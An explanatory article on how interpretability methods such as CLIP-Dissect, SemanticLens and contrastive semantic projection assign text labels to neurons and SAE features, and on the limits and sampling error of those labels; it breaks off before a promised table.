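# When the nearest text concept is a trustworthy label for a neuron, feature or direction

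## What a nearest-text label claims

A nearest-text label is the word or phrase from a fixed list that scores as most similar to some part of a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, use these labels to name parts that training left unnamed. An image classifier can have thousands of such parts, too many to study by hand. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) automatically labeled every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in under four minutes. Deciding how far to trust the labels is harder, partly because the same word can be read as several different claims.

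### Units and their activations

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to it and passes on the result, which is the neuron's activation for the current input. The activations for a set of photographs can be arranged in a spreadsheet with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. Labeling a neuron means writing a heading for its column.

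A column can also hold the activations of units other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts anything that gives a single number for each input as a unit. A channel of a convolutional network (an image network that slides small filters across the picture) is a unit if we average its grid of activations into one number. A direction is also a unit. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow, and a direction is another arrow in the same space. The direction's activation is the inner product of the two vectors, which we get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. In a layer of two neurons with activations (3, 1), the direction (0.6, 0.8) has activation 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

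Directions matter because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks encode more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still treats this as a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to separate the concepts. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each state h of a layer as a sum, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the z's are zero. Each learned direction is an SAE feature, and its z is its activation. Like neurons, these features have no labels after training, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal role in the network.

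### From annotators to embeddings

Automatic methods begin with *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which used pictures that people had already annotated. Its dataset, Broden, merges several collections and covers more than a thousand concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. For most of these, people had outlined the concept pixel by pixel. For each unit, the researchers marked the locations with the highest activations, using a cutoff that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all locations in the dataset. They then scored each concept by intersection over union (IoU), the area that lies in both the marks and the concept's outlines divided by the area that lies in either. The top-scoring concept became the unit's label if its IoU exceeded 0.04; otherwise the unit got none. The marks cover so little area that a high IoU is often impossible, so this threshold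 is stricter than it looks. For a concept that fills a tenth of the dataset, even perfectly placed marks give an IoU of only about 0.05.

The labels were decent in late layers and poor in early ones. Among the units of AlexNet (an early image classifier) that people could interpret, raters found 71 percent of the labels descriptive in the last convolutional layer and 37 percent in the first. For human-written labels, the figures were 91 and 82 percent. Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, which mixes the units without losing information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. The neurons of that network therefore lined up with human concepts much better than random mixtures of them did, though some random mixtures still matched a concept well enough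 to get a label.

Annotation was the bottleneck, because a unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden scores badly however clean its behavior, and adding a concept means outlining more images. As an example of the labor involved, OpenAI's *CLIP*, a page that introduces the model of that name, reports that annotating the 14 million images in ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects, took more than 25,000 workers. Oikarinen and Weng describe two later methods that reduced this work but did not eliminate it. A 2020 version of Network Dissection took its outlines from a segmentation model that had been trained on outlined images, and MILAN (2022) trained a captioning model on people's descriptions of the images that most activate a neuron.

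An embedding model let researchers drop this step. Such a model assigns each text or image a vector, called an embedding, so that similar things get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|), the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) have cosine similarity 1 because they point the same way and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

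CLIP embeds images and texts in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Training raises the similarities of the N real pairs and lowers the other N² − N. CLIP can then classify a photograph without further training by embedding the words "dog", "cat" and "horse" and choosing the word nearest to the photograph. CLIP-Dissect uses these similarities instead of the human-drawn outlines in Network Dissection, so its candidate labels can come from any list of words.

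Language models contain a comparable device, the unembedding matrix. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model starts from a vector for each token, and every layer adds its own output to that vector. The unembedding matrix, applied after the last layer, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of that vector with the final state is the token's score as the next piece of text, so tokens whose vectors line up with the state tend to score high. States halfway through the model have as many entries as the final one, so a researcher can score them with the same matrix, which is the idea behind the logit lens.

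### One scheme, and why it never comes back empty

For all their differences, these methods compute the same kind of thing. Given a unit u and a candidate set T of texts,

label(u) = argmax over t in T of sim(u, t),

that is, the text t with the highest similarity to the unit. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put neuron labeling in this form and let "neuron" cover directions and SAE features too. The methods differ in what they put in. Some describe the unit by its own vector, others by its activations on a set of inputs, the probing data. The list T may hold a thousand class names or a whole vocabulary, and sim may be a cosine, an IoU or something more elaborate. Some concept bottleneck models, which classify images from scores for named concepts alone, run the scheme backwards: they fix the text first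 and use similarity to it as the score.

A finite list always has a highest scorer, so the scheme always returns a label, even for pure noise. Suppose a unit's activations on 10,000 photographs are random numbers. Their correlation with any one word's scores will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Yet the best of 20,000 unrelated words will reach about 0.04, four standard deviations out, and that word becomes the label. Something similar seems to happen in practice. Oikarinen and Weng report an early-layer neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "music", for which neither human annotators nor MILAN could find a clear concept. A minimum score like Network Dissection's 0.04 can leave a unit unlabelled, but the formula alone has no minimum.

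The scheme also doesn't indicate when the right word is missing from the list. Oikarinen and Weng in effect tested this on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for one class, so the right answer is known. They scored each label by its cosine similarity to the class name in a sentence-embedding model. For the same neurons and photographs, the average was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Yan and colleagues' procedure returns several candidate labels with a guaranteed probability that the right one is among them, but the guarantee assumes that the right one is in T.

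### Three claims in one word

Suppose the scheme returns "dog" for a neuron in an image classifier. Taken narrowly, this is a claim about geometry, that on the chosen measure the neuron's vector or its record of activations is nearer to "dog" than to any other text on the list. Anyone with the same list, images and measure can recompute it. Most readers will also take the label as a claim about inputs, that the neuron is active when a photograph contains a dog and quiet when it doesn't. Many will also take it as a claim about effects, that the network uses the neuron to recognize dogs, so switching it off would make the network worse at recognizing them.

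Barez and colleagues require the last two together before saying that a neuron corresponds to a concept. Their example is a language-model neuron for "blue", which should activate strongly on the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and shift the output toward or away from blue things when a researcher raises or lowers its activation.

The claim about geometry can be true even when the claim about inputs is false. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six photographs and a neuron that fires on pets. A 1 in the first row means that the neuron fires on that photograph, and a 1 in any other row means that the row's concept applies to it.

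| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The scheme returns "pet" when that word is on the list. Without it, "dog" is the nearest text, with a score of 0.67, even though the neuron also fires on the cat. In a similar real case from Oikarinen and Weng, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to an early-layer neuron that probably detects stripes. Someone who took that label as a claim about inputs would be surprised to see the neuron fire on a striped shirt.

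Even if the neuron fires only on dogs, the claim about its effects can be false. Later layers may give the neuron almost no weight, or a dozen other neurons may carry the same information, so that switching this one off changes nothing. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to Network Dissection, since an IoU score doesn't measure whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. The objection identifies missing evidence without showing that any particular label is wrong.

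Of the three claims, the one about effects can be true even when the others are false. For example, a language-model unit might fire on "she picked up the leash and went out to walk the" and push the model toward "dog" as the next word. "Dog" is then a good label for the unit's effect on the output but a bad one for its inputs, because the text has not yet mentioned a dog.

### What makes a label trustworthy

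A label is trustworthy if it predicts something the labeling procedure did not use, and does so better than rival labels and better than chance. If the claim is about inputs, the label should predict the unit's activations on new inputs. If the claim is about effects, the label should predict how the output changes when a researcher changes the unit's value while the network is running. A claim about geometry alone needs no such test, but it gives no reason to expect any particular behavior from the network, so a label supported only by geometry is best treated as a guess to check.

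Testing a label on new inputs matters because the procedure chose it by searching the whole list for the text that best fit the old inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore want no overlap between the data used to choose a label and the data used to test it.

The comparison with chance matters. Oikarinen and Weng had crowd workers rate, from 1 to 5, how well CLIP-Dissect's labels described the images that most activated each neuron. The average was 3.57, but the workers also rated labels drawn at random from the word list, and those averaged 2.61. An average in the middle of the scale is therefore very weak evidence for a label, and the relevant figure is the difference of about one point.

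Comparing a label with rival labels is a harder test than comparing it with a random word. In the toy case, "dog" does much better than a random word would, because it covers two of the three photographs on which the neuron fires and raises no false alarms. Only the comparison with "pet" shows that "dog" is the wrong label. The same comparison matters for interventions. If switching the neuron off hurts recognition of cats as much as recognition of dogs, that is the result we would expect if the right label were "pet" rather than "dog".

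Yan and colleagues imagine a case where a rival label would matter a lot. A model that reads chest X-rays attributes a pneumonia diagnosis to a neuron labeled "lung opacity", but the neuron actually responds to markings that one hospital prints on its scans. If most of the patients with opacities came from that hospital, both labels would fit the probing data about equally well. Scans from a second hospital that show opacities but lack the markings would show which label is right.

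## Labeling vision neurons from the images that excite them

Most methods for labeling a vision neuron take the images that excite it most and use CLIP, or a similar model, to find a word for them. CLIP-Dissect established this approach in 2022, and researchers still compare newer methods with it.

### How CLIP-Dissect picks a word

The method takes a network, a set of N unlabeled probing images and a list of M words. It embeds every image and word with CLIP and builds an N × M table P, where Pᵢⱼ is the inner product of the embeddings of image i and word j. Each column therefore shows how well one word fits each image. The table doesn't depend on the network under study, so the same table can be used for all of its neurons.

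CLIP-Dissect then runs the images through the network and records the neuron's activation on each one, giving a vector q with N entries. Finally, it finds the word whose column best matches q.

Cosine similarity works badly as the measure, though it is the obvious choice. Oikarinen and Weng tried it on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, and it picked the right class for 16 percent of the neurons. Their preferred measure, soft WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information), got 95 percent right. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron.

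Soft WPMI estimates how likely it is that a word describes all the images that show the neuron's concept. It first turns each row of P into probabilities, just as CLIP does when it classifies an image:

p(t | xᵢ) = exp(10 Pᵢₜ) / Σₛ exp(10 Pᵢₛ), where s runs over the whole word list.

If we knew which images showed the neuron's concept, we could multiply these probabilities over that set. We don't, so the method gives each image a weight wᵢ, its assumed probability of belonging to the set. The weight is 0.998 for the most activating image, falls in a straight line to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others. The score of a word is then

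sim(t, q) = Σᵢ log(1 + wᵢ (p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) − λ log p(t),

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. An image with weight 0 adds log 1 = 0 to the sum, so only a hundred images count. If the word doesn't fit the top image at all, that image adds log 0.002, or about −6.2. A complete misfit at the hundredth image adds only about −3.5. One odd image therefore hurts a word without ruling it out.

The second term corrects for words that suit the top images of most neurons. The method computes the product Πᵢ (1 + wᵢ (p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) for every neuron in the layer, each with its own weights, and averages the results to get p(t). These words have a high p(t), which reduces their score. The word with the highest score becomes the label.

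### From known neurons to unknown ones

The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the probing images. Oikarinen and Weng got it with ImageNet photographs, the kind of image the network was trained on. When they kept the same neurons and class names but switched to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures from 100 other categories, accuracy fell to 46 percent.

CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron with a concept that appears in none of the images used to choose the label. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet using its images, CLIP-Dissect named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

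Final-layer neurons are also unusually easy to label, because training pushed each one to respond to a single class whose name was on the list. A hidden-layer neuron has no assigned class, and it may respond to several things or to something that no single word describes.

The results for hidden neurons are weaker. Two evaluators looked at the ten most activating images for each of 500 neurons and judged whether the label matched. The average score was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, with layer averages ranging from 0.41 in one middle layer to 0.82 in one first layer. These scores are inflated because the evaluators saw images from the same top hundred that CLIP-Dissect had used to choose the label.

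Oikarinen and Weng also ran a harder test of the labels. For each image, they found the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's prediction, then guessed the class from that neuron's label alone. CLIP-Dissect's labels gave the right class for 10.3 percent of images, Network Dissection's for 3.4 percent and MILAN's for 2.3 percent. A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time. High accuracy was unlikely because the neuron that contributes most to a prediction often represents something other than the class. The labels carry information about hidden neurons, but this test doesn't show how many of them are right.

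### Sixty-four neurons and 22 labels

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) got a much worse result in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They trained a network to sort photographs from ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes, into ten types such as bedrooms, kitchens and streets, then ran CLIP-Dissect on a late layer of 64 neurons. CLIP-Dissect had 20,000 words to choose from but produced only 22 distinct labels.

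The same label can be right for several neurons. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and found 19 neurons labeled "green" in the first layer of one model. Those labels are plausible because early layers mostly track colors and textures. Similarly, several neurons in a network that sorts rooms might respond to bedrooms.

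Dalal and colleagues tested each label on new pictures, which they found by searching Google Images for it. They counted the label as confirmed if the neuron fired on at least 80 percent of the results. Only eight neurons passed, and they had five distinct labels: "bathroom", "bedroom", "dining", "dresser" and "highways". Of the 48 neurons that ever fired, 31 fired less often on pictures of their own label than on those of the other labels.

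One neuron labeled "bedroom" fired on 9 percent of the bedroom pictures and 60 percent of the rest. Concept Induction, a rival method that reasons from human annotations of the objects in each photograph, labeled the same neuron "road". The neuron fired on every road picture, but also on 74 percent of the others. So "road" is a much better label than "bedroom", but it still describes the neuron's activity poorly.

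The size of the probing set may explain part of this failure. Dalal and colleagues used 1,370 photographs for Concept Induction. If CLIP-Dissect used about as many, its top hundred images made up about 7 percent of the set, and many of them may have barely excited the neuron. The top hundred make up less than 0.1 percent of the set of about 113,000 images that Oikarinen and Weng usually use.

A minimum score could in principle remove the bad labels. Oikarinen and Weng suggest a cutoff of 0.16. Their evaluators' judgments averaged 0.75 for labels above it and 0.53 for labels below it, so the score is informative but far from decisive. Dorszewski and colleagues instead treated labels as reliable if they scored above the average for their layer, which kept roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in a typical layer. But some labels will score above average even in a layer where all of them are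 poor, so this cutoff can't show that the labels it keeps are right.

### Giving the neuron a place in CLIP's space

CLIP-Dissect never gives the neuron an embedding of its own. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do exactly that. Their method, SemanticLens, takes the images that activate a neuron most and crops each one to the region that matters most to the neuron. It then embeds the crops with a CLIP-like model and averages them:

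θ = (1/K) Σₖ φ(xₖ),

where φ(x) is the embedding of image x and K is the number of images. About 30 images are enough on ImageNet. The label is the text t with the highest value of cos(θ, t) − cos(θ, t₀), where t₀ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The subtracted term is the same for every text, so it can't change which one wins. It does give the scores a zero point, and in one of their experiments a neuron whose best text scored below 0.025 got no label.

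Because neurons and texts share a space, a researcher can also type "watermark" and get back the nearest neurons. Neurons that match no label can be useful too. Dreyer and colleagues studied how an ImageNet classifier recognizes oxen and found relevant neurons that matched nothing on their list of concepts. They looked at the images that excite these neurons and saw that the neurons respond to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen.

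Averaging also has drawbacks. It weights the thirtieth image as heavily as the first, and if a neuron responds to two unrelated things, θ can fall between them, near a word that describes neither.

Captioning methods avoid the fixed list. MILAN, trained on people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons, describes each neuron from its 15 most activating images. Describe-and-Dissect, introduced in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), needs no such training. It captions each top image with an existing model, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws pictures of each candidate, and the method picks a description mainly by how strongly its pictures excite the neuron. The result can be a phrase such as "swimming shark", which no list of single words contains. Crowd raters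 chose these descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest competitor. However, the candidates all come from captions of the top images, so they can describe things that merely happen to be in those images.

### The cat in the carton

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) illustrates this problem with a neuron that responds to cartons. Because cats like to sit in cartons, many of the neuron's top images show both. CLIP places these images close to "cat", perhaps closer than to "carton", so the neuron gets the label "cat".

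Averaging over more images removes things that vary from one photograph to the next, such as a sofa or a garden, but it doesn't remove the cat, which is in most of them. Cropping helps more when the cat sits beside the carton than when it sits inside. Oikarinen and Weng describe a first-layer neuron that CLIP-Dissect labeled "underwater" when the true concept was probably closer to "blue". Human annotators made the same kind of mistake.

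We can't tell which label is right from the top images alone, because both fit them. We also need photographs of cats without cartons. If the neuron doesn't activate on those, "cat" is wrong.

The FALCON method (2023) introduced contrast images of this kind, which resemble the top images but barely activate the neuron. According to *CoSy* (2024), a paper on testing neuron labels, FALCON crops the top images and uses CLIP to match them with captions from a very large collection. It then deletes any concept that also appears in the contrast images. Bouanani and colleagues object that deleting a partly relevant concept outright can make the remaining label worse. They also report that only about 20 percent of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, so its developers turned to groups of neurons.

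### Subtracting what the contrast images share

Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) keeps the contrast images but subtracts by degrees. It starts from the same top images as SemanticLens. For each top image x⁺, it looks through the probing images on which the neuron's activation is below its average and picks the one most similar to x⁺ in CLIP's space. Call this contrast image x⁻. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, CSP computes

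v = φ(x⁺) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) φ(x⁻).

The inner product measures how much of the top image's embedding points in the direction of the contrast image's embedding, φ(x⁻). The strength γ sets how much of that component CSP removes, from none at γ = 0 to all of it at γ = 1, where the result is at right angles to φ(x⁻). CSP then adds up the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron more strongly, and chooses the text whose embedding has the highest inner product with the sum.

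A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let "carton" be the direction (1, 0) and "cat" the direction (0, 1), and let a photograph of a cat in a carton have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its nearest word is "cat". Suppose the contrast image shows only a cat and has the embedding (0, 1). The inner product of the two embeddings is 0.8, so subtracting 0.8 times the contrast embedding leaves (0.6, 0), which points exactly in the "carton" direction. Subtracting half as much leaves (0.6, 0.4), whose nearest word is already "carton".

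Bouanani and colleagues use a slightly more general linear model to explain when this works. Let c be the neuron's true concept and f the feature that tends to come with it, here the cat. They write the top image as αc + βf and assume that the contrast image contains only f. If f has length 1, the formula gives

v = αc + (1 − γ)βf − γα(c · f)f.

The middle term is what remains of the cat, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The last term is the part of the true concept that the subtraction also removes when c and f overlap (c · f > 0). CSP also subtracts anything else that real contrast images contain. If part of what excites the neuron is among those things, it will be missing from the label.

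The team tested CSP on 200 units in each of four groups, two from ResNet classifiers and two from SAEs trained on a CLIP model. The candidate labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. Each score below is a unit's activation on pictures that an image generator makes from the unit's label, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing images.

| Units | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | CSP, γ = 0.5 | CSP, γ = 1 |
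|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| SAE, Top-K type | 53.2 | 50.4 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| SAE, standard type | 33.4 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 34.7 |

At full strength, CSP beats both older methods in every row, though it leads CLIP-Dissect by only about a point in two of them. The standard errors are around two points, but the advantage over each method is statistically significant in a unit-by-unit comparison of the labels across all four groups. How the subtraction is done seems to matter, since subtracting the average contrast embedding from the average top embedding scored 28.4 on ResNet-50, hardly better than SemanticLens.

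CSP helps much less with weaker activations. The team also measured the correlation between each unit's activation on new photographs and how well the label fit each photograph according to SigLIP, another CLIP-like model. The average correlation was 0.24 for CSP, 0.23 for SemanticLens and 0.28 for Linear Explanations, a method that fits a unit's whole range of activations. All three are low, partly because of SigLIP's own errors, but a label that fully described when a unit is active should do much better.

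CSP can improve a label or make it worse. One SAE unit had a spider in almost all of its top images, and the older methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider". Its contrast images showed spiders and insects without webs, and CSP changed the label to "spider web". The unit's fifth-strongest image shows a web with no spider, which supports the change. For another unit, the older methods correctly chose "elephant". Its contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat, so full subtraction removed much of what elephants have in common with other animals, and CSP returned "elephant tree", a plant. With weaker subtraction (γ = 0.5), it returned "African elephant".

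Contrast images can also improve the list of candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed vision-language models a grid of top images, with or without a second grid of contrast images, and asked for labels. On average, 600 proposals contained 529 distinct labels with contrast images and 390 without them. Adding the proposals made with contrast images to the class names raised the generated-picture scores by about 10 percent, averaged across all labeling methods, compared with 8 percent for proposals made from the top images alone. Most of the gain therefore came from having better words to choose from, and the contrast added a little more.

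### A harder case: skin lesions

The last test, on melanoma detection, used close-up images of skin instead of everyday photographs. The team trained an SAE on a CLIP model specialized in skin lesions and labeled 64 of the SAE's features. The basic list of labels contained only the names of eight diagnoses. They extended it with labels that GPT-5.2 proposed from the images, again with and without contrast images. No suitable image generator was available, so they relied on the correlation between the features' activations and how well the labels fit the images, as judged by a dermatology model.

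With only the eight diagnoses to choose from, full-strength CSP had the lowest correlation of all the methods, 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens and 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. A possible reason is that skin close-ups look alike. The average similarity between top and contrast images was 0.96. For a pair that similar, full subtraction removes the whole shared part and leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. The removed part may contain most of the neuron's concept. Half-strength subtraction leaves the same remainder but also keeps 0.48 of the shared 0.96.

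Half-strength CSP did best, reaching 0.25, once the list included labels proposed with contrast images. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.23, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so 64 features are too few to establish which method is better. The best γ was about 0.5 here but close to 1 for everyday photographs, and Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose it in advance.

Good contrast images can rule out a label that only describes how a picture was taken. For example, several methods labeled a feature "trichoscopic close-up", but the contrast images were close-ups of the same kind, so that label could not explain why the feature was active. CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. No dermatologists judged the labels, so we don't know how useful they would be in practice.

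### How far these labels reach

At best, these methods support the claim that images that strongly excite a neuron tend to show the named concept, and often this holds only for the strongest activations. For some of their clearest neurons, Oikarinen and Weng also sampled images that produced weaker activations. The labels fit the top 0.1 percent of images by activation well, but many images in the top 1 and 5 percent showed quite different things. Labels for colors fit these weaker activations better than labels for objects did. Most of the images that activate a neuron labeled "bus" may therefore not contain a bus.

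The claim is also limited to images like the probing data and to distinctions that CLIP can make. Oikarinen and Weng found a first-layer neuron that responds to white backgrounds. CLIP-Dissect missed this because it is poor at picking out backgrounds. They expect similar trouble with specialized material such as astronomical images. CSP depends on CLIP even more, since it uses CLIP to choose the contrast images as well as to score the labels. A correlation test that uses SigLIP as the judge may miss errors that SigLIP shares with CLIP.

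None of this shows how the network uses the neuron. For example, Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to audit a melanoma classifier and found neurons for rulers, band-aids and reddish skin, none of which should affect a diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. But when they added a red tint to images of lesions other than melanoma, accuracy on those images still fell by more than 20 percent. The network became much less sensitive to such artifacts only when they retrained it on images with the artifacts added at random.

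## Choosing among thousands of labels: sampling error and scoring rules

CLIP-Dissect compares each neuron with thousands of words on a limited set of photographs, which makes it more likely that some word will match well by chance. The best-matching word may fit new photographs less well. Even a word that also fits new photographs can be a misleading label, because some scoring rules give the highest scores to labels that are too broad or too narrow.

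### How much of a score can be luck

Yan and colleagues describe labeling as machine learning in reverse, because it means finding a concept that matches a neuron instead of training a network to match a human concept. They can therefore use a result from learning theory that bounds the difference between a score on a sample and the true score.

Suppose that on each image the neuron is either active or not, and a word either applies or doesn't. The word's accuracy is the share of images on which the two agree. For one word chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on n randomly drawn images differs from the true accuracy by at most

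r = √(log(2/δ) / 2n).

A labeling method doesn't choose its word in advance, so the guarantee has to hold for every word on the list at once. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). If the list has |C| words and we allow each a failure probability of δ/|C|, the total is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

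|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √(log(2|C|/δ) / 2n) for every word in C.

With 20,000 words, 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, log(2|C|/δ) is log(800,000), or about 13.6, and the error is at most 0.026. The bound for a single word chosen in advance would be 0.014, so searching the whole list less than doubles it. The top-scoring word's true accuracy is at most 0.052 below that of the best word on the list, since the top-scoring word's score may be 0.026 too high and the best word's 0.026 too low.

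Sampling error is much larger for rare concepts. AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image that shows the concept than on a random image that doesn't. A useless label gets 0.5. The error has the same form as before, except that ρ(1 − ρ)n replaces n, where ρ is the share of images that show the concept. If the concept appears in one image per thousand, the error in our example grows to 0.82, because only about ten of the 10,000 images show the concept. A measured AUROC of 0.95 then guarantees only that the true value is above 0.13, so the label could still be useless. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 2.7 million images.

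For IoU, the error depends on the number of images on which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. It is about 0.12 with 500 such images and again 0.82 with ten.

Accuracy has the same problem. If a neuron is active on exactly the ten photographs out of 10,000 that show herons, the label "heron" has an accuracy of 1. A word that applies to none of the photographs still has an accuracy of 0.999, because it agrees with the neuron on the other 9,990. These scores differ by only 0.001, so an error of 0.026 is far too large to separate them.

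These are worst-case figures, so a label can still be right when its guarantee is too weak to be informative. When Yan and colleagues measured the errors directly for final-layer neurons of an ImageNet classifier, AUROC did much better than in their simulations, probably because these neurons separate their classes so well. They have no formula for correlation or for soft WPMI, the score that CLIP-Dissect uses. In simulations, the errors of both shrank roughly as 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many images. The size of the probing set can change a label. CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan", "signage" and "signage" using four set sizes from 100 to 50,000 images.

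The guarantee assumes that the list of words is finite and that the images are drawn independently from the population of interest. It also takes as given the rule for deciding which images show a concept, which in CLIP-Dissect is CLIP. More photographs give a better estimate of how closely the neuron's activations match CLIP's scores, but they don't correct CLIP's mistakes, so a neuron that responds to white backgrounds could still get the wrong label after a million photographs.

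### Returning a set of labels

A bootstrap shows how much a label depends on the particular photographs in the probing set. Yan and colleagues draw a new set of the same size at random from the old one, with replacement, so some photographs repeat and others drop out. They run the labeling method on 100 such sets and count how often it picks each label. They then collect labels, from most to least frequent, until those labels account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. With CLIP-Dissect this takes only about 30 percent more time than a single run, because the activations and embeddings need to be computed only once.

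On ResNet-50, Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because Network Dissection also uses the concept's location in the image. But CLIP-Dissect was more stable on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so Network Dissection isn't more stable in general.

| Network | Runs that gave the most common label: Network Dissection | Runs that gave the most common label: CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs: Network Dissection | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs: CLIP-Dissect |
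|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

A stable label can still be wrong. For example, a method that labeled every neuron "dog" would be perfectly stable. Resampling also doesn't help with the neuron that responds to cartons, because most of its top photographs would still have a cat in them.

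The set is guaranteed to contain the right label only if that label is on the list and its true score beats every other label's by some margin Δ. For accuracy, the probability that a single run picks the wrong label is then at most 2|C| exp(−nΔ²/2). With |C| = 20,000 words and n = 10,000 images, this bound is 0.0006 for a margin of 0.06. For a margin of 0.04 it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The heron neuron's margin is far smaller, because even a word that applies to no photograph scores only 0.001 below the right label. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same photographs. If those photographs are misleading, many runs will tend to be wrong at once.

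### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Even with unlimited photographs, the scoring rule limits how good the chosen label can be. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with the toy neuron that fires on the pets among six animals. Two rates matter here. The fit rate is how often the label applies to images that activate the neuron. The firing rate is how often the neuron is active on images to which the label applies.

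| Label | Fit rate | Firing rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IoU picks out "pet", whereas the fit rate can't separate "pet" from "animal" and the firing rate can't separate it from "dog" or "cat". The two rates are usually called "recall" and "precision", but papers differ on which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues use the label to predict the neuron, so they call the fit rate "recall" and the firing rate "precision". Yan and colleagues use the neuron to detect the concept, so they swap the names.

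Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two tests for any scoring rule. Both start with a neuron and a list of the images to which its correct label applies. The missing-labels test removes a random half of these images, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random images until the list is twice as long, which makes the label too broad. Either change should lower the score. A rule passes if, in each test, the score drops by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for more than 90 percent of neurons. It must meet this threshold on both real neurons and idealized ones that match a concept perfectly.

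Only five of the 18 rules clearly passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. F1 is the harmonic mean of the fit rate and the firing rate. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots these two rates against each other at different cutoffs for deciding that an image shows the concept. The figures below are for real neurons, averaged over eight settings with vision and language models.

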